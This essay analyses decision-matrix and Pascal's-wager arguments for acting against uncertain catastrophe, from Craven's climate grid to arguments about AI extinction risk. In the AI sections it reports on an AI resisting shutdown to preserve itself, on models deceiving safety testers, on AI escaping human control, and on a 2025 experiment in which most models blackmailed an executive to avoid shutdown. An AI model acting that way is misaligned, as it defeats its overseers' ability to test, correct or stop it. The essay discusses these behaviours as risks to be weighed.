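# Decision matrix arguments for acting under uncertainty about AI catastrophe

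## The decision matrix and its use in the climate debate

A decision matrix is a table for comparing choices whose outcomes are uncertain. Each row stands for something we could do, each column for a way the world might be, and each box shows the outcome of that choice in that world. A decision matrix argument is an argument, based on such a table, that we should act against a danger before we know whether it is real. The argument became widely known in the debate over climate change, and people now apply it to catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

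Greg Craven, a high school science teacher in Oregon, made the climate version famous. In the spring of 2007 he posted a YouTube video titled "The Most Terrifying Video You'll Ever See". *A rural teacher with global reach*, in the Christian Science Monitor, gave its length as nine minutes and 33 seconds and described a man in a purple T-shirt drawing a simple diagram on a whiteboard. The diagram came from Craven's classroom, and he told Johnson (2009), in *30 Seconds with... Greg Craven*, that he used it with his students. Two years after Craven posted it, the video had about seven and a half million views.

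Craven explained his motive in a podcast interview, Point of Inquiry's *Greg Craven* (2009). Before spending money or giving up freedoms, people wanted to know whether warming was real, whether humans caused it, how bad it would be and whether anyone could stop it. Craven found this natural, but thought it meant demanding a certainty that science cannot give. So he set aside the question of what was true and compared the consequences of each choice in each case.

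His grid had the choices across the top and the two possibilities down the side. Decision theorists usually turn the table the other way, with a row for each choice, and in that layout Craven's boxes come out like this:

| | Global warming is not real | Global warming is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Needless expense, at worst a global depression | A smiley face: we acted in time |
| **Do not act** | Nothing spent and nothing lost | Economic collapse along with social and environmental catastrophe |

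Craven deliberately made the two bad boxes extreme. For needless action he used the outcome sceptics feared most, which the blogger dana1981 (2014), in *Time is running out on climate denial*, summed up as draconian regulation that sets off a recession. For inaction when warming is real, he used the other side's extreme. According to a hostile but close account by the science blog Stoat, *Greg Craven’s viral climate ‘decision grid’ video* (2015), he then argued that we cannot choose whether warming is real, only whether to act. Since inaction could lead to the worst box in the grid, and that box is so bad, he concluded that we should rule it out by acting. This is why he said, about a minute into the video, that "we don't need to know" whether warming is real. A few minutes later he added that filling in the intermediate cases would not change the conclusion.

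One box is inconsistent with the others. If needless action could cause a depression, so could necessary action, since the money is spent either way. A reader made this point in July 2007 in a comment on a blog post by Zivkovic (2007), and another reader replied that Craven had put the worst possible result in one box and the most likely result in the other. That seems right, and it means he filled the top row by two different standards. Putting "depression" in both boxes of the top row fixes the mistake without defeating the argument, because a depression is still better than a depression plus every other kind of breakdown.

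The grid also had a more serious fault. Craven told Point of Inquiry that within 24 hours viewers had "poked a very huge hole in the argument", and he accepted that "you do have to talk about some evidence". He did not explain the objection in the interview, but the same reader under Zivkovic's post described one that fits. The reasoning stays the same if "global warming" is replaced with any nonsense that would be disastrous if true. Anyone who accepts the grid as Craven first drew it therefore has to act against every alleged disaster of the same size. The obvious reply is that some of these disasters are likelier than others, but that brings back the question of how likely each one is, which the grid was supposed to make unnecessary.

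Craven answered with more videos, first a short series called "Patching Holes" and then "How It All Ends". In a note included in Elephant Journal's *The Most Terrifying Video You’ll Ever See* (2009), he said the second series had seven hours of material and that he made it after going through tens of thousands of critical comments. Criticism of that series led to a book, *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2009).

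The book keeps the grid but changes the argument. *What's the Worst that Could Happen*, a review in New Humanist, goes through the new boxes. The box for acting now against a real danger no longer has a smiley face, and instead shows some short-term damage to the economy in exchange for large long-term benefits. The reviewer says the hardest part of the grid to assess is the probability that warming is real, together with the size of its effects. To help with this, Craven offers a "credibility spectrum", a ranking of sources by expertise, likely bias, track record and reputation at stake. Readers rank the sources before looking at what each has said, so that they cannot promote a source merely for agreeing with them. Craven's own version puts national academies of science at the top, near organisations whose statements go against their usual interests, such as oil and car companies that called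 for limits on emissions, and puts individual lay people at the bottom.

Craven then fills in the grid using his own judgment as an example, in a passage that another review, Hot Topic's *What's the worst that could happen*, quotes. He looks at the statements from the sources he trusts most, asks "What are the chances they're all out to lunch?", and votes for slamming on the brakes, because he can recover from spilled coffee but not from driving off a cliff. The coffee and the cliff correspond to the two bad boxes in his 2007 grid. The question about the chances is new, and his conclusion depends mostly on the answer.

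The repaired argument no longer compels everyone to accept its conclusion. In the video, Craven had hoped that hardline sceptics and panicked activists could agree on action, because both could admit that they might be wrong. The book ends with templates for readers to complete, and a reader who trusts different sources may complete them differently. When a sceptic objected to the grid under the Hot Topic review, one of the replies was that he believed different scientists from the ones Craven found persuasive, which is an ordinary dispute about evidence.

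### Reading a decision matrix

In a decision matrix, a *choice* is something the decision-maker can do, and a *state* is a way the world might be that the decision-maker does not control. A choice and a state together produce an *outcome*, and the *value* of an outcome is a number for how good or bad it is. The states have to be independent of the choices. "The danger is real" can be a state, meaning that the catastrophe will come unless something prevents it. It is easy to break the independence condition by accident, for example by treating "the catastrophe happens" as a state, when whether it happens depends partly on what we do.

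Suppose acting causes a loss of 10 units, an unprevented catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, and acting always prevents the catastrophe. Any unit will do, as long as every box uses the same one.

| | Danger is not real | Danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | −10 | −10 |
| **Do not act** | 0 | −1,000 |

If we act, we lose 10 whether or not the danger is real. Acting protects us completely if the danger is real and achieves nothing if it is not. If we do not act, we lose 1,000 if the danger is real and nothing if it is not.

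A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a state is. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* illustrates this with a coin game. The game costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads, so the player ends up either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, each with a probability of one half. The expected value of playing is (½ × 2) + (½ × −1), or 50 cents, while the expected value of not playing is zero. If the prize were only two dollars, the expected value of playing would also be zero, and neither choice would be better than the other.

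If the danger in the example above has a probability of one in ten, not acting has an expected value of (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × −1,000), which is −100. Acting has an expected value of −10, since its value is −10 in both states, so acting is much better. If the probability is one in a thousand, acting still has an expected value of −10, but not acting has one of only −1, so not acting is better. The four boxes are the same in both cases, so they do not give enough information to choose by expected value, which is the gap in the argument of Craven's video.

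Decision theorists call a choice a decision under *risk* when the chooser has probabilities for the states, and a decision under *uncertainty* when the chooser has none. Craven's video treated climate policy as a decision under uncertainty, but his book treats it as a decision under risk, though with rough figures. Haynes (2010), in *A Teacher’s Primer on Climate Action*, compared the book's method to buying insurance, where people weigh rough probabilities and losses against what they can afford.

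### Pascal and his forerunners

A reader commenting on Zivkovic's post said that the first criticism Craven addressed was that he had reinvented Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal wrote the wager in the mid-seventeenth century, in notes for his unfinished *Pensées*. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal argued that reason cannot settle the question but we must still live one way or the other, so we should consider what we stand to win and lose. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

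Pascal drew no table himself. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, draws one from the text, and with its columns in the same order as those above it looks like this:

| | God does not exist | God exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Wager for God** | Inconvenience in life | Infinite gain |
| **Wager against God** | Worldly pleasures | Misery |

Let *p* be the probability that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is *p* times infinity, plus (1 − *p*) times some finite inconvenience. Any share of infinity is infinite, so the total is infinite whether *p* is one half or one in a billion, provided it is not zero. The expected value of wagering against God is finite, at least if the misery is. Wagering for God wins, and nobody has had to say how likely God is. (Pascal's notes also contain a simpler argument, on which the wagerer does at least as well in every state.)

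The idea was already old. Around the year 300 the Christian writer Arnobius argued that nobody can prove anything about the future, and that it is more rational to believe whichever of two uncertain things brings some hope. If the promise is empty, the believer is in no danger, but if it is true, the unbeliever has suffered "the greatest loss". Franklin applies Arnobius's sentence to carbon emissions to show how little the argument depends on religion. In this version, cutting emissions carries no danger if the warnings prove groundless, while not cutting them brings the greatest loss if the warnings prove true. In 1637 the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond weighed a pinprick lasting a quarter of an hour against unlimited torment. A year later the English theologian William Chillingworth observed that people reason the same way about money, and that anyone would spend a penny on a small hope of gaining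 a hundred thousand pounds.

Like Pascal's grid, Craven's has two choices and two possible states of the world, the facts are in dispute, and the stakes are much higher in one column than in the other. The choice is also forced in both cases, because someone who puts off a decision about God is living as if there were none, and a country that waits for the climate debate to end is not acting in the meantime. Pascal's largest stake is the reward for choosing rightly, whereas Craven's is the penalty for choosing wrongly, which makes his argument closer to those of Arnobius and Sirmond.

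The most important difference is between infinite and finite stakes. If minus infinity replaces −1,000 in the running example, not acting is the worse choice at every probability above zero. If the figure stays at −1,000, the answer depends on the probability. Craven's claim that we do not need to know would therefore hold, by the test of expected value, only if a climate catastrophe were infinitely bad. Stoat complained that the video treated it as if it were, although the economic estimates, as the blogger recalled them, put the damage at perhaps a tenth or a fifth of world output by 2100. Franklin thinks that even Pascal's wager does not need an infinite reward, because a finite mind can hardly tell one from a reward that is merely enormous. He substitutes a finite payoff that he labels HUGE and finds that the wager is still a good bet. But he concedes that a small enough probability could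 now cancel the payoff, and he leaves each person to judge honestly whether theirs is that small.

Pascal and Craven also differ in what they recommend. People usually read the wager as advice about what to believe, and nobody can believe something just because believing it would benefit them. Franklin replies that Pascal knew this and was recommending actions, such as going to mass, that might lead to faith. Faith was still the aim, whereas Craven's argument requires only action. The physical world, he told Grist, "reacts only to our actions", so a government that cuts emissions while doubting the science gets the same climate as one that cuts them with conviction. But Pascal's gambler stakes only his own life and soul, while a climate policy spends the money of people who never agreed to the bet, and much of the benefit goes to people not yet born.

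The older and bolder form of the argument still appears in Tidman's *Pascal's Climate Wager* (2022), which applies Pascal's table to the causes of climate change and concludes that "no one needs to prove or disprove anything" before acting. Craven had made nearly the same claim in 2007 and then given it up. Tidman's version depends on the premise that measures such as renewable energy would be worth having even if humans were not warming the planet. If so, acting costs little or nothing whether or not humans are causing the warming, and the probability that they are hardly matters. But the premise has to be shown for the particular measures in question, which the table cannot do.

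### What the table leaves open

Choosing a row from a completed table requires a decision rule, and Craven alone used several. In the video he compared the worst that could follow from each choice. In the book he also advised readers to think of themselves as "choosing your future regrets", which emphasises the gap between what we got and what we could have had. To Grist he spoke of the best bet "given the risks and probabilities", which is close to expected value. In the running example, the first two rules favour acting however unlikely the danger is, while expected value favours it only when the danger is likely enough. Which rule we ought to follow is a question about rational choice that facts about the climate or AI cannot settle.

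If the rule uses probabilities, someone has to estimate how probable the danger is and give evidence for the estimate. Craven could refer his readers to a joint statement by national science academies. Other dangers lack a comparable body of settled research, and informed people may give estimates that differ by a large factor.

The −10 entry for acting against a real danger is correct only if acting always works. If the policy fails completely, the entry should be −1,010, because we pay for the precaution and suffer the catastrophe. Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Franklin notes that Pascal did not believe wagering for God guaranteed salvation, only that it gave grace a chance to act.

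The remaining number, the −10 in the other column, represents the harm from acting on a false alarm. Craven put a global depression there for the sake of argument. A commenter on dana1981's post instead put a benefit there, in the form of cheaper energy and fewer deaths from dirty air. The harm also depends on how long the policy lasts. dana1981 argued that a government can scale back a policy that has gone too far, while many changes to the climate are irreversible. The sceptic who commented on the Hot Topic review used the ability to change policy as an argument against Craven, saying that if we can revise the decision every few years, a cautious start, or even a delay, need not commit us to the worst box. Others answered that emissions accumulate, so waiting ten years would use up perhaps half the time left to fix the problem. The grid can't represent this disagreement about timing because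 it has only two rows and no dates.

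## How the argument is made about AI

In the climate debate, "act" had a fairly clear meaning, cutting emissions, but in arguments about AI it can mean at least three things. We might only take the danger seriously, which takes some attention and research time. We might spend money and effort on reducing the danger while companies go on building more powerful systems. Or we might stop or slow the building, and give up whatever good those systems would have done in the meantime. Writers often slide from one of these conclusions to another. But the loss in the top row of the table is very different in each case, so an argument strong enough to justify taking the danger seriously may be much too weak to justify a halt.

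### Leben's wager

The philosopher Derek Leben's 2020 article *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* follows Pascal most closely. It begins with the chemist Otto Rössler, who sued the European physics laboratory CERN in 2008 because its new particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none called it impossible. If any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain, the physicists should have left the collider off. Leben avoids this conclusion by counting a possible catastrophe only if it is likely enough to be plausible. He thinks extinction by AI passes this threshold, while Rössler's black hole may not.

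The argument has three premises: a plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss, and there is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity. It follows that we should not create AI, by which Leben means AI with general intelligence. He finds all three premises very credible but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks the table lacks a column for the possibility that humanity might be unable to survive some other threat without superintelligent AI. In that case, not creating it would also lead to extinction.

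| | Neither danger is real | AI would destroy humanity | Humanity cannot survive without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do not create AI** | Life as it is | Life as it is | Infinite loss |
| **Create AI** | Finite gains, such as an end to poverty and disease | Infinite loss | Finite gains, and survival |

Leben fills every box. With an infinite loss now in each row, he says that the two losses cancel out, which leaves only the finite gains to compare, and creating AI wins. He sees the same pattern in the case of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that they have kept the peace between large states since 1945, so someone who opposes them has to consider the wars that might have happened without them. (Leben does not defend Waltz's claim.)

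The two infinite losses do not cancel, because infinity minus infinity has no defined value. Expected value therefore cannot rank the two rows, and adding finite gains to one of them does not change that. If we use a large finite loss instead, the two catastrophes cancel only when they are equally likely. Suppose the loss is 1,000, as in the running example, and there is a 10% chance that AI would destroy us and a 1% chance that we would die without it. Creating AI then has an expected loss of 100 and not creating it an expected loss of 10, so the benefits of AI would need an expected value of more than 90 to outweigh the added risk. Leben's threshold obscures this difference because it treats 1% and 10% alike once both are plausible.

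In his bottom-right and top-right boxes, Leben also assumes that the choice is between creating AI now and never creating it. He takes the idea that humanity might need AI from an Isaac Asimov story about the heat death of the universe, which is not an urgent problem. If the threat is distant, we could build AI later, when we know more about doing it safely. But Leben is right that extinction may belong in both rows, and most people who use the table to argue for caution leave it out of the cautious row.

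### Taking the danger seriously

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His argument does not require the possible loss to be infinite. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm.

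Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the supplier, Thiokol, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours against launching. Thiokol at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one of them asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management later told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

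The Challenger launch is an easy case for the principle because the engineers were only asking NASA to wait for warmer weather. Price also admits that the experts were easier to identify than they are for AI. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, whereas AI researchers are making predictions about systems that nobody has built, and they disagree with each other.

| | The danger is not real | The danger is real |
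|---|---|---|
| **Take the warnings seriously** | Some time and money, with no amount given | Blank |
| **Set the warnings aside** | Blank | Up to eight billion deaths, and harm to the biosphere |

Price can leave so much blank because his demand is modest. He argues that when one kind of error is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency departments do the reverse with suspected heart attacks, accepting many false alarms so that they miss few real cases. With AI, wrongly dismissing the danger would be by far the worse error, so Price thinks that people who want to set it aside must meet a much higher standard than people who want to examine it. This applies to experts too, who must allow for the chance that they are mistaken.

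Price's argument about the burden of proof seems right if the question is whether to examine the danger. But courts and hospitals both compare the harm two kinds of error would do, and a false alarm would do much more harm if it led to a halt in AI development. To support a halt, the argument would have to be made again with that harm included.

Price comes close to a stronger conclusion when he looks for an acceptable level of risk. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. A limit on acceptable risk is a far stronger demand than a bar for taking a risk seriously. Anyone who accepts this limit and also believes the estimates of several per cent common among AI researchers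 should want development to stop, but Price recommends only that we govern short-term and long-term risks together. He also does not explain what would count as one flight for AI, which could be a new model, a year of development or the whole enterprise.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) makes an equally modest case in a few premises. He argues that we should allow at least a 1% chance that someone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, within five years. He also argues that we cannot be confident humanity would long survive this, and that we should not neglect such a credible risk. He concludes that AI calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but he does not specify the measures. The 1% is the chance of building superintelligence, and the chance of a catastrophe within the same period is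 lower because we might build it and survive.

A reader, fergusq, replied that even if the 1% figure is correct, working on AI safety is a poor use of effort. Companies and governments already fund it, and in the reader's view nobody can do useful research on a technology that does not exist yet. Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to judge the second point. He does not need to settle it if he only wants people to stop dismissing the subject, but anyone asking for money has to show that the work would improve safety.

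### Spending on reducing it

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a 2024 blog post, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks for money, regulation, treaties and a massive collective effort to find out how to control AI that exceeds human ability. Most of the post replies to people who see no need to worry. His general answer is that nobody knows how to make such AI behave as intended, and with so much at stake, we should have very strong evidence before we conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

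Some people told Bengio that AI lacks true intelligence. He answers that the danger depends on what a system can do, however it does it. Others thought human-level AI was decades away, and he replies that nobody can be sure of that, while laws and treaties take years to put in place. He points out to those who expect AI to be kind that a system with the goal of preserving itself would have a reason to stop us from switching it off, and that someone might give it that goal. Companies may not choose the safe design, since fossil fuel producers and the makers of the drug thalidomide found it profitable to impose risks on everyone else.

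These replies are all about whether the danger is real. His answer to people who want to speed up AI research is the one that compares whole rows:

| | Advanced AI would stay under control anyway | Advanced AI would escape control |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down and invest in safety** | The benefits arrive later | A chance to solve the problem first and then have the benefits |
| **Race ahead** | The benefits arrive sooner, perhaps including a doubled life expectancy | Everyone dies, or people lose their freedom and democracy |

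Bengio describes all four boxes in words, including the one for a false alarm, in which we "find the cure for cancer a bit later". He does not say how much later, or how many people would die while waiting. He firmly supports spending on safety and says, more tentatively, that slowing down may be worthwhile. He responds to the charge that this is Pascal's wager by arguing that the losses need not be infinite and the probabilities are not tiny, citing a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

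The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a simple calculation in favour of working to reduce the risk. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is 0.001 times a world population of more than eight billion, so he must mean a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 5% to 4.9%. If mathematicians removed only a thousandth of a 5% risk, the expected saving would be about 400,000 lives. Either number would justify a great deal of mathematical work, but both assume that the work succeeds, and Gowers does not estimate how likely that is.

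The writer Cory Doctorow, who shared a stage with Bengio in Montreal, thought Bengio was making an "AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager". In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he asks how anyone would know that they had lost the bet. His example is the more than $1.4 trillion that he says people have spent trying to create superhuman AI. That is an odd choice, because Bengio was asking for precautions against such AI. The question is still fair to ask about precautions, since another year without a catastrophe does not prove that the danger was never there.

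Doctorow then offers a bet of his own. He does not believe in the AI danger, but he and Bengio both want open, auditable digital systems that work as international public goods. Doctorow wants them now, to reduce the power of large technology companies. He suggests building them first, and promises to help fight the superhuman AI afterwards if it is still a threat. As with Tidman's case for renewable energy, the policy is supposed to be worth having whether or not the danger is real. It is unclear whether it would do much to reduce the danger Bengio fears.

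### Stopping or slowing development

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

| | The jump would succeed | The jump would fail |
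|---|---|---|
| **Wait for the ship** | Five minutes lost | Five minutes lost |
| **Jump** | No time lost | Four people die |

In the driver's matrix, every box is filled in and the probability is known. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Häggström lists three differences. First, nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case. Second, its stakes are vastly greater, both in the good the product might do and in the eight billion lives at risk. Third, the driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint.

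The benefits grow along with the losses, so the difference in stakes does not clearly support that conclusion. Suppose everyone in the taxi has 40 years left to live. A 1% risk of death shortens their lives by nearly five months on average, which is far too much to give up for five minutes. The same risk for the whole world would also shorten lives by about five months on average, if everyone had 40 years left. Medical advances that gave everyone an extra year would outweigh that loss, at least if we count only people now alive and if caution meant losing the advances altogether. Häggström can answer that caution would only delay them. He also puts the risk in double digits, and at 10% the average loss rises to four years.

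An unknown probability of catastrophe is a reason for restraint if developers have to prove their product safe, and Häggström says that they do. Without that requirement it is not automatically a reason, since the probability might turn out to be lower than 1%. He argues that developers' current tests cannot prove safety. No finite set of tests covers every situation in which a model will be used, a clever enough model could deceive its testers, and the testers themselves are exposed to it before anyone knows that it is safe. He compares the situation to the first nuclear test in 1945. We now know that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but physicists had not completely ruled this out when it went ahead.

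Häggström's point about permission is the strongest of the three, because it holds even if the bet is a good one. He accepts that giving every person a veto, as patients have in medicine, would end most large projects. He asks instead for democratic consent from informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety. He thinks the companies should stop, but since they probably will not do so voluntarily, he wants strict regulation in the United States followed by binding treaties.

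The philosopher Michael LaBossiere reaches a similar conclusion without any calculation in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026). He wrote it in September, soon after employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. He considers whether the people giving the warning are lying, right or sincerely mistaken, and uses the comparison of a neighbour whose home project might blow up the neighbourhood. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar comparison, in which Boeing's head of safety announces, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

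| | The builders are lying | The builders are right | The builders are sincerely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop them** | Blank | We avoid the catastrophe | The threat ends |
| **Let them continue** | Blank | Mass death | Nobody dies, but the threat goes on |

He thinks it should be uncontroversial to stop the builders if they are right. If they are sincerely wrong, he thinks we should still stop them unless we *know* they are wrong, and with AI we don't. He adds that nobody should be free to keep making such a threat, even an empty one. A common objection is that someone else would build it anyway. He answers that humans could stop everybody, as they have tried to do with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though he admits countries cheat a bit.

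LaBossiere's grid has no entry for what would be lost by stopping. That omission is easy to overlook when the example is one neighbour with a dangerous hobby, but stopping AI would also affect everyone who might have benefited from it. His standard, "unless we know they are wrong", is also very demanding, and would forbid many harmless projects if their builders were anxious enough. His argument has an advantage over Craven's first grid, where any imaginary disaster would do, because here the people raising the alarm are the ones building the technology. But he suspects that they are exaggerating, since talk of doom can be good marketing, distract from present harms, and lead to regulation that keeps out smaller competitors. If that is why they are raising the alarm, the column that applies is the one he leaves blank.

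### How the AI case differs from the climate case

Craven could point to measurements of a warming planet and a well-understood cause. Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI, calls climate change the stronger known risk in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026). He says the probability of catastrophe from AI is more uncertain and experts dispute the mechanism. He cites some evidence about parts of that mechanism from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic placed sixteen leading models in a simulated company and threatened them with shutdown. A majority tried to blackmail the executive responsible. This is evidence that models can act against people to preserve themselves, but it falls far short of showing that they could cause human extinction. Bengio accepts that nobody can simulate the future of AI as scientists simulate the climate, which leaves expert judgment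 and arguments that are only partly quantitative.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 blog post, notes that few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem for much of its history, while many AI practitioners openly admit serious concerns. Craven's credibility spectrum gives extra weight to organisations that speak against their own interests, so it would seem to give extra weight to the practitioners' warnings, unless LaBossiere is right that sounding dangerous has commercial advantages.

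The costs of cutting emissions and making AI safer also differ. Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's energy, transport and industry. Second Thoughts estimates that this would cost many trillions of dollars, most of which would replace spending on fossil fuels, and calls the dollar cost of AI safety measures trivial in comparison. This is plausible for research and testing, but slowing AI would also mean giving up useful applications, as the same post acknowledges. Companies and their investors would lose income, and patients could wait longer for new treatments. With both emissions and AI, the people who profit from the risky activity leave most of the possible damage to others, as Bengio points out.

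The biggest difference may be timing. Each tenth of a degree of warming does a little more harm, which gives governments some time to watch and adjust, but AI might become uncontrollable at a threshold nobody can locate in advance. According to Second Thoughts in 2023, there was still time to prepare because the really serious risks were in the medium and long term. Chatonsky reports that by February 2026 OpenAI was describing one of its models as "instrumental in creating itself", after using it to debug its own training. If AI speeds up its own development, the sceptic's proposal to start cautiously and revise the decision every few years is much riskier than it was for the climate, because the danger could arrive between revisions.

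## Whether acting is better in every case

People who use a decision matrix to argue for caution often say that we should act whether or not the danger is real. Taken literally, this means that acting would turn out better in both cases. Decision theorists call this *dominance*. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. If acting dominated not acting, we could choose it without estimating how likely the danger is.

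In the running example, acting is not better in every case, because if the alarm is false, acting loses 10 and doing nothing loses nothing. That difference is tiny next to what acting saves if the danger is real, but dominance doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so acting fails to dominate if it does worse in even one column.

The claim is easier to defend if it means only that acting can be right even when the danger later proves unreal. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire ends up slightly poorer than a neighbour who went without, but buying it was sensible given what she knew. Whether acting was right still depends on how likely the danger looked at the time.

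### Pascal's three arguments

Hacking divided Pascal's reasoning into three arguments, which he called dominance, expectation and dominating expectation. In *The great decision (1658?)* (2013), he wrote that logicians had been mistaken to dismiss the wager and that all three arguments are valid, meaning that their conclusions follow from their premises.

The argument from dominance is the simplest. Pascal wrote that "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing", so wagering for God can only help. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* supposes, for example, that if there is no God, believers get 250 units of happiness out of life and atheists only 200, because religion is a comfort. The argument fails if these numbers are reversed, as they are for a cheerful hedonist or a miserable puritan. Pascal has an imaginary opponent raise this problem by objecting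 that "I may perhaps wager too much". The same objection applies to the running example, where a false alarm has a value of −10.

Pascal answered with the argument from expectation, which treats God's existence as an even bet on which we stake one life. The bet breaks even if the prize is two lives and would be foolish to refuse if it is three, so refusing an eternity of life would be even more foolish. Hacking accepted the logic but called the even odds "a monstrous premiss". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a lottery ticket either wins or loses, but nobody concludes from this that its chance of winning is one half.

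The argument from dominating expectation is the familiar one in which the reward is infinite, so the odds need not be even. Wagering for God may not be better in every case, but it has the higher expected value for anyone who gives God's existence a probability above zero.

With finite stakes, a choice can still be the better bet across a limited range of probabilities. Suppose everyone in a debate puts the probability of danger between 5% and 50%. In the running example, the expected value of doing nothing then lies between −50 and −500, while acting stays at −10, so they can all agree to act even if they disagree about the probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use a similar idea to repair Pascal's wager without an infinite reward. The wager only has to persuade a finite number of people, so there is a lowest nonzero probability that any of them gives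 to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward makes the wager worth taking even at that probability. A theologian can perhaps suppose a reward as large as the argument needs, but people who worry about AI can't do the same with the badness of extinction, which doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks it is.

Craven's video compares the worst outcomes of acting and not acting. It is not an argument from dominance, although it sounds like one, because acting needlessly leads to an economic depression in his matrix. His book relies on expected value, as do most of the arguments about AI. Bengio and Häggström both accept that caution has drawbacks if the danger is not real, so their arguments work only if the danger is likely enough to justify caution. Leben's premise about infinite loss is a version of the argument from dominating expectation, with a threshold added.

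LaBossiere comes closest to a dominance argument, since he recommends stopping the builders of AI whether they are right about the danger or sincerely wrong. But he leaves out the loss from stopping. If we include it, letting the builders continue is better when they are wrong, unless ending the threat is worth more than the benefits we would give up.

In *Blaise and Bayes* (2012), Alan Hájek disagrees with Hacking and argues that all three of Pascal's arguments are invalid. A well-known objection to the argument from dominating expectation is that infinity makes too many choices equally good. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does a plan to wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even ignoring the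 wager and going for a hamburger has infinite expected value, as long as there is some chance you will end up wagering for God anyway.

An infinite loss creates a similar problem for Leben. If extinction is infinitely bad, a policy that cuts its probability from 50% to 5% still has an expected value of minus infinity, the same as doing nothing. His threshold helps only if a policy lowers the probability below the level he counts as plausible. This is a strange result for an argument about safety, since most safety work aims to make a catastrophe less likely, not impossible. A finite loss avoids the problem, because 5% of a large loss is much less than 50% of it.

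### Columns that depend on the choice

Dominance can also seem to support doing nothing. Suppose we relabel the columns of the running example according to whether the catastrophe happens:

| | Catastrophe does not happen | Catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | −10 | −1,010 |
| **Do not act** | 0 | −1,000 |

Doing nothing saves us money whether or not the catastrophe happens, and if it does happen, we suffer it even if we acted. Doing nothing is therefore better by 10 in both columns, so it dominates. By the same reasoning, we should never wear a seat belt or take a vaccine.

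The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more everyday example in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam and draws a table with one column for passing and one for failing. She would have more fun not studying whether she passes or fails, so she concludes that not studying dominates. Her mistake is to forget that studying affects whether she passes.

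When we compare two boxes in the same column, we assume that we would be in that column whichever choice we made. The student who studies and passes might well have failed if she hadn't studied, so she should compare passing without fun to failing with fun, which are in different columns. We should also compare across columns in the relabelled matrix. If the danger is real and acting always works, acting puts us in the top left box, at −10, doing nothing puts us in the bottom right, at −1,000, and neither choice puts us in the −1,010 box.

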